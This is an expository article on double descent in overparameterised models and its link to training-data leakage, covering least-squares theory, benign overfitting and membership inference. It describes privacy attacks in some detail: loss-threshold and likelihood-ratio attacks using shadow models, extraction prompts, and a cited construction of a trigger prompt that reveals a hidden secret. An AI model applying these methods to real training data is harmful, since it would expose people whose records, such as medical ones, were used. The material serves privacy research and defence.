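# Double descent and memorisation: test error and training-data leakage in overparameterised networks

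## What interpolation, memorisation and membership inference mean

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on new data falls as the model gains adjustable parameters, climbs to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit all of its training data, and then falls again. Models beyond the peak are overparameterised, which means they have more parameters than they need to fit every training example exactly. They can fit even the mistakes in their training data and still predict new data well.

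The same close fit raises a privacy question. A model's behaviour may reveal which examples it was trained on, and if those examples are hospital records, that alone can expose a patient. A model that performs equally well on training data and new data gives an observer little evidence for telling them apart, so accuracy and privacy can improve together, but they do not always. Distinguishing these cases requires some definitions.

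### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

A learning algorithm receives n training examples, each consisting of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, such as "cat". It adjusts the model's p parameters until the predictions match the labels. A loss function scores each prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The squared loss is the squared difference between a predicted number and the true one. Most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Training error is the average loss over the training examples, and test error is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A classifier that gets 100% of its training images right and 92% of new ones has a gap of 0.08 in 0-1 loss.

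Classical statistics predicts a U-shaped curve for test error as models grow. For squared loss, the expected test error, averaged over models of the same kind trained on different training sets, is the sum of three terms: the squared bias (how far the models' average prediction is from the truth), the variance (how widely their predictions scatter around that average) and the noise in the labels, which no model can predict. A small model has high bias because it cannot express the pattern. A larger one has less bias but more variance, because it also fits chance features of its training set. The usual advice was to choose the model size at the bottom of the U. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error will usually generalise badly.

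A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which it can do so. A model with a single output needs roughly one parameter per example, so the overparameterisation ratio γ = p/n, parameters divided by training examples, is about 1 at the threshold. A classifier with K classes must fit K outputs per example, so it needs about K times as many parameters. Belkin and colleagues extended the textbook curve of test error past this threshold. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes and found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or some 50 hidden units. By this rule, ImageNet, with about a million photographs in a thousand classes, would need about a billion parameters. Many image networks of the time had fewer, so even a very large network may not be overparameterised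 for its data.

To the right of the threshold, every model has zero training error, yet test error falls again, often below the lowest point of the U. This second descent is consistent with the bias-variance decomposition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. It contradicts only the assumption that variance keeps growing. Variance rises sharply near the threshold, where the fit is extremely sensitive to noise, and can shrink again beyond it. Theorists can derive the whole curve for linear regression and a few other tractable models, but a complete theory is still lacking, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

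Many experiments on double descent deliberately add label noise, meaning wrong or random labels, which makes the peak easier to see. Label noise is also useful for studying memorisation. The other examples don't predict a random label, so a network that reproduces it must have learned it from that one example. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that networks trained in the standard way usually fit the mislabelled images in their training sets, and reach high training accuracy even on large datasets with entirely random labels.

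### Three senses of memorisation

Researchers use the word "memorise" for at least three different things, and a result about one of them may not hold for another.

In the weakest sense, a model has memorised an example if it fits that example exactly. An interpolating model has by definition memorised its whole training set in this sense. This criterion is too coarse to be much use for assessing privacy, though, because the model would have labelled many of those examples correctly without training on them.

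A stricter sense compares the model with what it would have been otherwise. Feldman and Zhang define the memorisation of a training example as a difference of two probabilities, taken over the randomness of training:

mem = Pr[correct label, trained with the example] − Pr[correct label, trained without it]

Counterfactual memorisation is how much more often networks give an example its training label when they have trained on it than when they have not. Suppose that 100 networks trained with a clear photograph of a cat all label it correctly, and that 97 of 100 networks trained without it do so too. Its score is 0.03. A cat mislabelled "lorry" might be labelled "lorry" by 99 of the networks that trained on it and by one of those that did not, for a score of 0.98. Measuring this by leaving out one example at a time from a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and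 Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and for every image compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. These included both mislabelled images and merely unusual ones, which the score alone cannot distinguish, as *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, also stresses.

The third sense is reproduction, which matters most for models that generate text or images. Under the usual definition, given in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023), a sequence is extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation. If the prompt "Their email address is" brings out a real address from the training data, that address is extractable. Testers often give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it continues word for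 word. This needs no retraining, but some text is easy to predict, so a match doesn't always show memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training set. The model produced the exact next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) for about 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorisation.

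A failure to extract text can also be mistaken for a lack of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues compared books inside and outside the training data of another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and showed that it had memorised 50-token passages that it would generate with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷. No realistic number of attempts would extract such a passage.

Better tests would not fully close these gaps. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that neither counterfactual memorisation nor extractability bounds the other when the memorisation score depends only on the probabilities the model assigns along the example's own text, as it usually does. They construct one mechanism that memorises a secret nobody can extract, and another that reveals a secret in full when given a reserved trigger prompt, even though no score based on the model's loss detects it. A finding that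 "leakage" rose or fell therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

### The membership inference experiment

Membership inference asks for less than extraction. The attacker already holds an example and wants to know only whether it was in the training set. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) it counts as the most general form of data leakage, with the recovery of training examples as a stronger attack. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set it up as an experiment:

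1. Draw a training set of n examples at random from some population.
2. Train a model on it.
3. Flip a fair coin.
4. On heads, pick one of the training examples at random (a member). On tails, draw a fresh example from the population (a non-member).
5. Show the attacker the example with its label and give access to the model. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member".

The attacker may know the size of the training set and the population it came from. Neither fact helps identify members without access to the model, because over many repetitions members and non-members follow the same distribution. Any success above guessing must therefore come from the model's behaviour.

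Membership advantage measures an attacker's success as the true positive rate (the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members). It is 0 on average for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. If an attacker says "member" for 700 of 1,000 members and 550 of 1,000 non-members, the advantage is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. The attacker is right in 1,150 of the 2,000 cases, or 57.5%. When the two groups are the same size, as here, advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one.

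### Two attacks, and why averages mislead

The loss-threshold attack, also from Yeom and colleagues, classifies an example as a member if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. It works because training reduces the loss on training examples faster than on others. In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) plotted the losses on members and non-members for 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The two distributions moved apart as training went on.

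*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right about 60% of the time, but it was poor at identifying members. Its "member" verdicts should have been most reliable for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, yet only 48% of those were correct. Those images were easy, so the network did well on them whether or not it had trained on them. The attack's successes came from images with high loss, and the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified no members.

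Average accuracy also doesn't show who is at risk. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, while Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but in a population of a million, Attack A gives certain answers about 1,000 people and Attack B gives none. For the people most exposed, usually those with unusual records, the relevant figure is the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, which is the share of members an attacker can identify while almost never mistaking a non-member for a member.

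To do better at this, Carlini and colleagues built the likelihood-ratio attack, which sets a separate standard for each example. The attacker first trains many reference models (also called shadow models) on data like the target's, 256 of them in the main experiments, so that each example is in the training set of half of them. For a given example, the attacker records the probability p that each reference model assigns to the correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the values from models that trained on the example and another to the values from models that did not. The attacker then computes the same value for the target model and divides its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second. If the ratio exceeds a cutoff, the attacker classifies the example as a member.

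Two invented photographs show the difference. Reference models give the correct label of an easy photograph a probability of about 0.99 whether or not they trained on it. For an odd photograph, the probability is about 0.9 from models that trained on it and 0.1 from those that did not. If the target model gives 0.99 for the easy photograph and 0.85 for the odd one, the loss-threshold attack would rank the easy photograph as the more likely member because its loss is lower. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 for the easy photograph and very high for the odd one, so the odd one is almost certainly a member.

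In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the new attack raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 59.4% to 63.8%. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 8.4% of the members, while the loss-threshold attack found none. At the same false positive rate on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the new attack found 27.6%.

The reliability of a "member" verdict also depends on how common members are among the candidates an attacker tests. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) repeated the likelihood-ratio attack on a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network and identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, 99% of "member" verdicts are correct if half of the candidates are members, 92% if one in ten is, and 51% if one in a hundred is. Stronger measures against overfitting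 cut the true positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7% and slightly raised test accuracy, so the attack's success depends on how a network was trained as well as how large it is.

### The generalisation gap as a measure of leakage

Yeom and colleagues also proved an exact link between leakage and the generalisation gap. Suppose the loss never exceeds some number B. Their attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the model's loss on the example divided by B.

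The proof takes a few lines. An attacker's advantage is equally the probability of answering "non-member" for a true non-member, minus the probability of giving that answer for a member. For this attacker, the former is the average loss on fresh examples divided by B, which is the test error over B. The latter is the training error over B. Subtracting gives

advantage = (test error − training error) / B = generalisation gap / B

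where the errors are averages over possible training sets. With 0-1 loss, B is 1 and the attack becomes very simple: say "member" if the model classifies the example correctly. Against a network with 100% training accuracy and 92% test accuracy, its advantage is 0.08.

A wide gap thus guarantees some leakage, but a narrow gap does not rule it out. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a training algorithm deliberately designed to leak, which plants a set of secret responses in the model for each training example. These responses barely change the model's accuracy or its gap, but someone with the key can check them to tell almost perfectly which examples were in the training data.

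Ordinary training can also leave traces that the accuracy gap does not show. The conventional network that Jebreel and colleagues attacked classified 99.94% of its training images and 93.63% of its test images correctly, a gap of about 6 percentage points, but its average cross-entropy loss was 71 times higher on the test images. A model that generalises better sometimes leaks more. Carlini and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that all had perfect training accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks had higher test accuracy (90%, compared with 65% for ImageNet), but they were easier to attack at low false positive rates.

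The theorem has a puzzling implication for double descent, which is that a larger network would be both more accurate and more private during the second descent. Past the interpolation threshold the training error is zero, so the generalisation gap equals the test error. If a classifier's test error peaks at 40% and then falls to 10% as the network grows, the advantage of this attack also falls, from 0.40 to 0.10.

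The theorem of Yeom and colleagues establishes what happens to their own crude attack during the second descent, but it does not establish whether leakage as a whole also falls. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, note that when a regression model fits its training data exactly, an attacker who can see the loss can identify training examples every time by checking whether it is zero, however small the test error becomes. They therefore hide the true label from the attacker, and even then they can prove for one linear model that leakage eventually rises with the number of parameters.

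## Why test error peaks and then falls: least-squares theory

Double descent appears even in linear regression, where theorists can calculate the whole test-error curve. Each training example has p numerical features and a label, which is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance σ². The vector β contains the true weights, or coefficients. The data matrix X has one row for each of the n examples and one column for each feature. Least squares chooses coefficients b that minimise the sum of squared differences between predictions and labels.

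When p is smaller than n, there is usually one best b, and it does not fit the labels exactly. When p equals n, one b fits all the labels exactly. When p is larger than n, infinitely many do, and test error depends on which one training finds. Theorists mostly study the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, leads to this solution. If b starts at zero, it remains a combination of the training inputs, because each step adds another such combination. Only one exact fit has that form. Every other exact fit adds to it a component perpendicular to all the training inputs, which makes b longer without changing any training prediction. Lafon and Thomas (2021) give the full proof for small enough steps in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*.

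### Why noise does most damage at the threshold

An invented case with two training examples shows the mechanism. The true label equals the first feature, which is 1 in both examples, but noise has raised the second label to 1.1. The second feature is 0 in the first example and 0.1 in the second, and the third feature is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Neither of these features affects the true label, so the correct coefficients are 1, 0 and 0.

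| Features used | Fitted coefficients | Distance from the true coefficients | Smallest singular value of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.05, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.09 | 1.41 |

With one feature, least squares averages the two labels. With two, the model can fit both labels, but only the second feature can account for the difference of 0.1 between them. That feature also differs by 0.1 between the examples, so its coefficient must be 1, and an error of 0.1 in a label becomes an error of 1 in the coefficient. With a third feature that differs by 2 between the examples, a small coefficient on that feature accounts for most of the difference between the labels.

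The singular values s₁, s₂, … of the data matrix measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks coefficients in different directions when it turns them into predictions. Fitting runs this process backwards: it divides the part of the labels that belongs to each direction by that direction's singular value. When a singular value is close to zero, the division magnifies noise enormously. For independent features of variance 1, the variance of the predictions is

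σ² × (1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) uses a standard matrix theorem to show why the peak in test error centres on p = n. Adding a feature never raises the data matrix's smallest singular value when p is below n, and never lowers it from p = n onwards. Any low point is therefore at p = n, though it need not be deep. The paper also constructs a model from waves whose columns in the data matrix are perpendicular and equally long up to the threshold, so the singular values are all equal and noise does not make the error blow up.

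### The exact curve for independent features

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the curve for independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. They let n and p grow together at a fixed ratio γ = p/n. Write r² for the squared length of β, which measures the strength of the signal. The excess error, meaning test error minus the unavoidable noise σ², approaches

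σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

The terms with σ² are variance. For Gaussian (bell-curve) features, the sum of the 1/s² terms averages p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it. For large n, these approach γ/(1 − γ) and 1/(γ − 1), which both grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

The term with r² is squared bias. The minimum-norm solution is a linear combination of the n training inputs, so it can only capture the part of β that lies in the subspace they span. Because this subspace is random, that part has on average a fraction n/p = 1/γ of the squared length of β, and the model misses the rest. Below the threshold the training inputs span every direction, so there is no bias.

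With r² = σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

Excess error falls steeply in the second descent, but only towards that of a model that ignores the data and always predicts zero, which is r² = 1. The overparameterised models approach this figure from above because their coefficients shrink, so the very large models predict values close to zero. At γ = 10, the squared length of b averages about 0.21, compared with 1 for the true coefficients.

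A stronger signal helps overparameterised models a little. With r² = 5, the best one has γ of about 1.8 and an excess error of about 3.5, which is lower than the error of 5 from predicting zero. But a model with γ = 0.5 has an excess error of 1.

The table also doesn't show the first descent of the usual double descent curve, because even the smallest model in this setting includes every relevant feature and so has no bias for a larger model to remove.

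The same formula shows that, for fixed p, adding training data can increase test error. A model with 1,000 parameters has an excess error of 1.5 with 500 training examples and about 10 with 909, because the additional examples bring it close to the threshold.

Parts of this picture are much older than the term "double descent". Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, trace the behaviour back at least to observations by Trunk in 1979. In 1991 LeCun and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix to study how extra examples can harm linear regression. Opper, who applied statistical physics to learning, reported similar behaviour in 1995 and 2001, as did Advani and Saxe in 2017. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* likens the interpolation threshold, where the variance diverges, to a phase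 transition. In 2018 Belkin and colleagues showed the full curve across many kinds of model.

### How ridge regularisation removes the peak

The peak comes from dividing by small singular values, and ridge regression is a long-standing remedy. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the squared length of b. In each direction, this replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + λ), which is nearly the same when s is large but goes to zero as s does. In the two-feature case above, λ = 0.1 changes the fitted coefficients from 1 and 1 to 1.00 and 0.10. The drawback is that the model no longer fits its training labels exactly. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect.

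For independent features, the best penalty is λ = pσ²/r². With r² = σ² = 1, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives excess errors of 0.41, 0.59, 0.64, 0.78 and 0.95 at the five ratios in the table. There is no peak, and every value is below the error of predicting zero. In practice nobody knows σ² or r², but Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from all the others, does equally well in the limit of large n and p.

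Nakkiran and colleagues proved a stronger result for Gaussian features of equal variance. With the best λ, an additional training example never increases the expected error, whatever n and p are. Their proof uses the same matrix theorem as McKelvey's. An extra example cannot lower any singular value, and with the best penalty the error is a sum of terms σ²/(s² + λ), each of which falls as its singular value s rises. They also compared models of different sizes on one fixed problem, where each model uses only a random projection of a larger set of features. With the best λ for each size, a larger model is never worse.

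The guarantee depends on the assumptions. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample with two features. In 98% of examples the first feature is 1, the second is 0 and the label is exactly 1. In the other 2% the first feature is 0, the second is 1 and the label is +20 or −20 at random. With the best ridge penalty λ, the expected error is below 8.157 with one training example and above 8.179 with two. The same λ applies to both features, but little shrinkage is best for the clean first feature and a lot is best for the noisy second one.

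The harm in this case is tiny, and tuning also worked in experiments far outside the settings the theorem covers. One experiment used 30 features, half with a large variance and half with a small one. Without regularisation, test error peaked twice, near 15 and 30 training examples, and tuned ridge removed both peaks. It also largely removed the peak for small image networks, although the best λ depended on the network's size. Much of the double descent in the literature therefore reflects too little regularisation, but that does not explain why the largest models are often the best.

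### How a larger model can predict better

One reason is that small models lack features that matter. Hastie and colleagues represent this by letting part of the signal depend on features the model does not have. The missing part adds to the bias and acts as extra noise during fitting. Suppose that r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of the signal is missing. By their formula, every model below the threshold is then worse than predicting zero, which has an error of 5. A model with γ of about 5 has an error of about 4.6, so the best model is overparameterised, though it is only slightly better than predicting zero.

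Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, derive exact errors on both sides of the threshold for a similar case. The signal is a sum of D waves with random weights. The model uses p of the waves, chosen at random, and trains on readings at n of D positions. With noise-free readings at half of the positions, a model that uses all the waves has half the error of predicting zero, while no model below the threshold does better than predicting zero. Their formulas imply that with noisy readings, the best overparameterised model still has the lowest error as long as the noise has less total energy than the signal. When the noise has more, predicting zero has a lower error than any of the models.

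Larger gains are possible when features are correlated. Some weighted combinations of features (strong directions) then vary a lot from example to example, while others (weak directions) barely vary. In another model that Hastie and colleagues study, a few hidden variables determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. The strong directions follow the hidden variables and contain the signal, and each new feature helps average out the measurement noise. In their calculations with 20 hidden variables, error falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

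Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best possible linear rule. This is benign overfitting. Their answer depends on the variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … of the data along its different directions. Let k be the number of strong directions. Formally, it is the smallest number one can set aside so that the remaining variances add up to at least a constant multiple of n times the largest of them. The effective number of weak directions is

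R = (sum of the remaining v)² / (sum of the remaining v²)

which equals their actual number if all their variances are the same. When k is well below n, the contribution of label noise to the excess error is, up to constant factors,

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

Overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n, R is much larger than n, and the fit preserves the signal. The fit preserves the signal if the sum of all the variances, divided by the largest variance, is small compared with n.

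With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001, k/n and n/R are both 0.01, so fitting all the noise adds only about 2% of σ² to the test error, up to the constant. The variances add up to 20, which is also small compared with 1,000. If all 100,000 directions were equally strong instead, the noise would do just as little harm, but the minimum-norm solution would capture only 1% of the squared length of β, which is the useless second descent in the table. Good predictions therefore depend on having a few strong directions as well as the many weak ones that make fitting the noise harmless.

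The weak directions absorb noise because there are so many of them. In the example, the weak features of each training example have a squared length of about 10 and are almost perpendicular to those of every other example. The model can therefore fit an error in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's weak features to b. This changes the prediction for that example by the full error but barely changes the prediction for a new one, a difference that also matters for leakage. The weak directions also act like a ridge penalty of about 10 on the strong ones, so an exact fit can be regularised without an explicit penalty. In the example, this shrinks the strong coefficients by only 1%.

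Bartlett and colleagues show that these conditions are hard to meet with infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution of data, because the variance of the kth direction must then shrink at almost exactly the rate 1/k, with a logarithmic correction. The conditions are easy to meet when the number of directions is finite but much larger than n. It is then enough to add a small, equal amount of variance to every direction, as long as the total added is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

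The result also depends on how the size of a solution is measured. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to solutions that minimise other measures of size. When size is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, a common choice when only a few features matter, overfitting can be benign for Gaussian data but not for other data, or the reverse. Results for Gaussian features may therefore not hold for real ones.

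Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, solved a model closer to a neural network. It has one hidden layer of N units with fixed random incoming weights, and training adjusts only the N output weights. The number of parameters can then grow while the inputs stay the same. They calculated the test error as N, n and the input dimension grow in proportion.

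In this model, the peak at N = n appears even when the labels contain no noise. One explanation, from Hastie and colleagues, is that the nonlinear part of each unit's response behaves much like random noise added to a linear feature. Beyond the threshold, error falls steadily and is lowest when N is far larger than n, without any assumption about missing features. The best ridge penalty λ depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Below a critical ratio some penalty helps, but above it the best λ is zero, because the nonlinear part of the responses already acts as a penalty. In that case, very wide models that fit their training data almost exactly perform best. If λ is tuned at each size, the peak disappears in this model too, and error falls over the whole range as N grows.

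### What fixed features leave out

All these results concern features that stay fixed during training. Very wide networks come close to this if their parameters start at a suitable scale, because training then hardly moves the parameters. In this regime, called lazy training, the network's output is approximately linear in the small parameter changes, and the features are the output's sensitivities to each parameter at the start. To apply their formulas here, Hastie and colleagues must also assume that only the means and covariances of the features affect the error. They confirmed this for one kind of nonlinear feature, which gives exactly the curve in the table. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly cover even lazy networks, because its proof requires features built from independent components, which lazy networks lack.

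Most networks of practical interest learn their features, so the data matrix changes during training in response to the labels and any noise in them. Linear theory takes the strong and weak directions as given, so it cannot predict which directions a network will make strong, or whether the signal will end up in them. The number of parameters also does not reliably locate the threshold when the features can adapt to the training data. The argument for the minimum-norm solution relies on predictions that are linear in the parameters, so it is also unclear which of the many exact fits training will reach. Hastie and colleagues call this question "broadly open" for fully nonlinear models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network fits its data but not how it learns features.

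## Why more parameters can expose training points: theory for linear models

The least-squares model that explains the peak in test error can also be used to calculate leakage. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan and colleagues proved that once a minimum-norm regression has enough parameters, adding more makes its training examples easier to identify, even while its test error falls. They proved this by comparing two variances.

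### An attack that does not use the label

Each example has D independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. Its label is a weighted sum of all D features plus noise of variance σ². The true weights are random, with a squared length of about 1, so the labels have variance 1 + σ². The model uses only the first p features, where p is larger than n, and training finds the minimum-norm solution.

The attacker knows the input, the model's output for it, the number of training examples, the training method and the data distribution, but not the label or the true weights. Real attackers often wouldn't have the label, since people build models to predict labels they don't have.

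The model interpolates, so its output on a training example equals the label. The variance of that output is therefore 1 + σ², however many parameters the model has.

On a new example, the output has two parts. One comes from the signal the model has recovered, and for a typical input it has variance n/D. The other comes from fitted noise. The D − p features that the model lacks act as extra noise, so the training labels contain noise of total variance 1 + σ² − p/D. The fit passes this on to new predictions, multiplied by the factor n/(p − n − 1) from the least-squares variance formula. Together:

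variance on a new example = n/D + (1 + σ² − p/D) × n/(p − n − 1)

This shrinks as p grows. When n and p are large and D is far larger than p, it approaches (1 + σ²)/(γ − 1). The output's variance is then γ − 1 times as large on a training example as on a new one.

In both cases the output follows a bell curve centred on zero, so only the widths differ. The best attack answers "member" wherever the members' curve is higher. For γ above 2, that means outputs far from zero. If q is the ratio of the two variances (or its inverse, if the ratio is below 1), the advantage is

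2 × [Φ(√(q ln q/(q − 1))) − Φ(√(ln q/(q − 1)))]

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. At γ = 10 with σ² = 1, the variances are 2 and 0.22, and the curves cross at −0.74 and 0.74. Outputs outside that range occur for 60% of members and 12% of non-members, so the advantage is 0.48.

The formulas give the following values for σ² = 1. Test error here includes the noise in the new label.

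| γ | Variance ratio (member to non-member) | Test error | Best advantage without the label | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.22 | 0.48 | 27% |
| 101 | 100 | 2.02 | 0.80 | 74% |

Just past the interpolation threshold, the model's outputs vary more on new examples than the labels do, so the attacker should answer "member" when an output is close to zero. The difference in variance disappears as γ rises to 2, so test error and leakage both fall over that range. Beyond γ = 2, test error keeps falling but leakage rises.

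The last column shows that similar advantages can mean very different risks. At γ = 1.1 the attacker has only weak evidence about anyone, because outputs near zero are common for both members and non-members. At γ = 10 a large output is rare for a non-member, so the attacker can identify over a quarter of the members with high confidence.

### Why the best attack can strengthen as the gap narrows

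In this limit, test error equals 1 + σ² plus the variance of the output on a new example. Test error falls only because that variance falls, which also makes training examples easier to distinguish from new ones.

Yeom and colleagues' gap-based attack does not benefit from this. Its advantage is proportional to the generalisation gap, which here equals the test error and drops from 22 to 2.02 down the table. The attack requires a bounded loss, but if the bound is high enough to have little effect on the gap, the advantage falls by a factor of about eleven.

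An attacker who knows the exact label can still identify every member by checking for zero loss. If labels contain continuous noise, the model's output matches a new example's label exactly with probability zero, so the advantage is 1 at every γ above 1. This includes γ = 2, where the best attack without the label does no better than guessing. Rounding the labels or outputs would make the check less reliable. The result also does not apply to classification, where a model often predicts the right class for new examples too.

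Below the threshold, this attack gets stronger gradually as parameters are added. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) starts from a standard identity for least squares with fewer parameters than examples. The error on a training example is 1 − h times the error the model would make on it if trained without it. The leverage h measures how strongly an example's label affects the model's prediction for that example. Its average over the training set is p/n, or γ. If every example has about this leverage, an attacker who uses only the size of the error has an advantage of about 0.05 at γ = 0.1, 0.32 at γ = 0.5 and 0.80 at γ = 0.9. At the threshold, the leverage reaches 1, the training error falls to zero and the attack becomes perfect.

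The theorem of Tan and colleagues averages over examples, whereas Dorseuil and colleagues ask which ones are most at risk. When n is much larger than p, leaving an example out of training raises its expected loss by about

2ε²m/(n − p)

where ε is the distance of its label from the true rule and m is the squared distance of its input from the centre of the data, measured relative to the data's spread. The most exposed examples thus have both an unusual input and a label that the true rule predicts badly. With p fixed, each example's exposure falls roughly in proportion to 1/n as the dataset grows.

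The "best" attack in the table is the best for someone who sees one output and knows its exact distribution for members and non-members. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers must estimate these distributions, for instance from reference models, and may do worse. Attackers who see more than that output may do better. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) shows that the optimal attack needs the model's parameters as well as its outputs when the model is trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples.

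### How much the vulnerable model has learned

With σ² = 1, always predicting zero gives a test error of 2. Every model in the table does worse, partly because D is far larger than p, so each model lacks nearly all the features that determine the label.

The finite case that Tan and colleagues simulated, with n = 100, D = 3,000 and σ = 1, has the same problem. Their formula gives a test error of about 2.07 at p = 1,500 and 2.001 at p = 3,000, the largest model possible. No overparameterised model in this experiment has a lower test error than predicting zero, yet the best attack's advantage still reaches about 0.56 at p = 1,500 and 0.67 at p = 3,000.

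The largest model has every relevant feature, but from 100 examples it recovers only a thirtieth of the squared length of the true weights, and fitted noise cancels this gain. The model predicts values near zero on new inputs but returns the training labels on training inputs. In this respect it resembles a lookup table, so an attacker can tell which examples it was trained on.

The trade-off between test error and privacy still holds in a case where the model learns something. Suppose that D = 2n and the labels contain almost no noise, so that predicting zero gives an error of 1. By the same formulas, a model with p = 1.5n also has an error of 1, and the best attack that doesn't use the label has no advantage. Using all the features (p = 2n) halves the error to 0.5 and raises the advantage to 0.17, which is far less than the 0.80 in the table.

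In the ideal case of benign overfitting, a hypothetical model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts the signal perfectly on new examples. Its outputs have variance 1 + σ² on training examples and 1 on new ones. With σ² = 1, the advantage is again 0.17, because only the fitted noise distinguishes the two groups.

That low figure depends on the attacker not knowing the true weights. An attacker with another accurate model could estimate the signal and subtract it from the output. This would leave almost nothing for a new example, but it would leave the label noise for a training example. Good generalisation therefore protects the model much less against a well-informed attacker than against a poorly informed one.

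### Simulations with other kinds of features

Tan and colleagues also measured leakage in three settings that their theorem does not cover. In each, they trained a model many times on fresh data, with and without a chosen example. They estimated the best possible advantage by comparing the histograms of the model's outputs for that example, then averaged the estimates over 20 examples.

- **Latent features.** This is the hidden-variable model of Hastie and colleagues, with 20 hidden variables and 200 training examples.
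- **Fourier series.** The model reconstructs a noise-free signal made of 1,024 waves from 128 readings at random times. The motivating example is a hospital that models a patient's blood glucose, where an attacker wants to know whether the patient visited at a particular time.
- **Random ReLU features.** This is the kind of network that Mei and Montanari analysed, with hidden units that output zero when their input is negative. There are 100 training examples, each with 5,000 underlying variables.

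In all three settings, leakage rose with the number of parameters once the model was sufficiently overparameterised. The latent-feature result is the most informative, because large models predict well in that setting. But the simulation results include leakage without the corresponding test errors, so they don't show how much accuracy improved as leakage rose.

### Ridge penalties and noisy outputs

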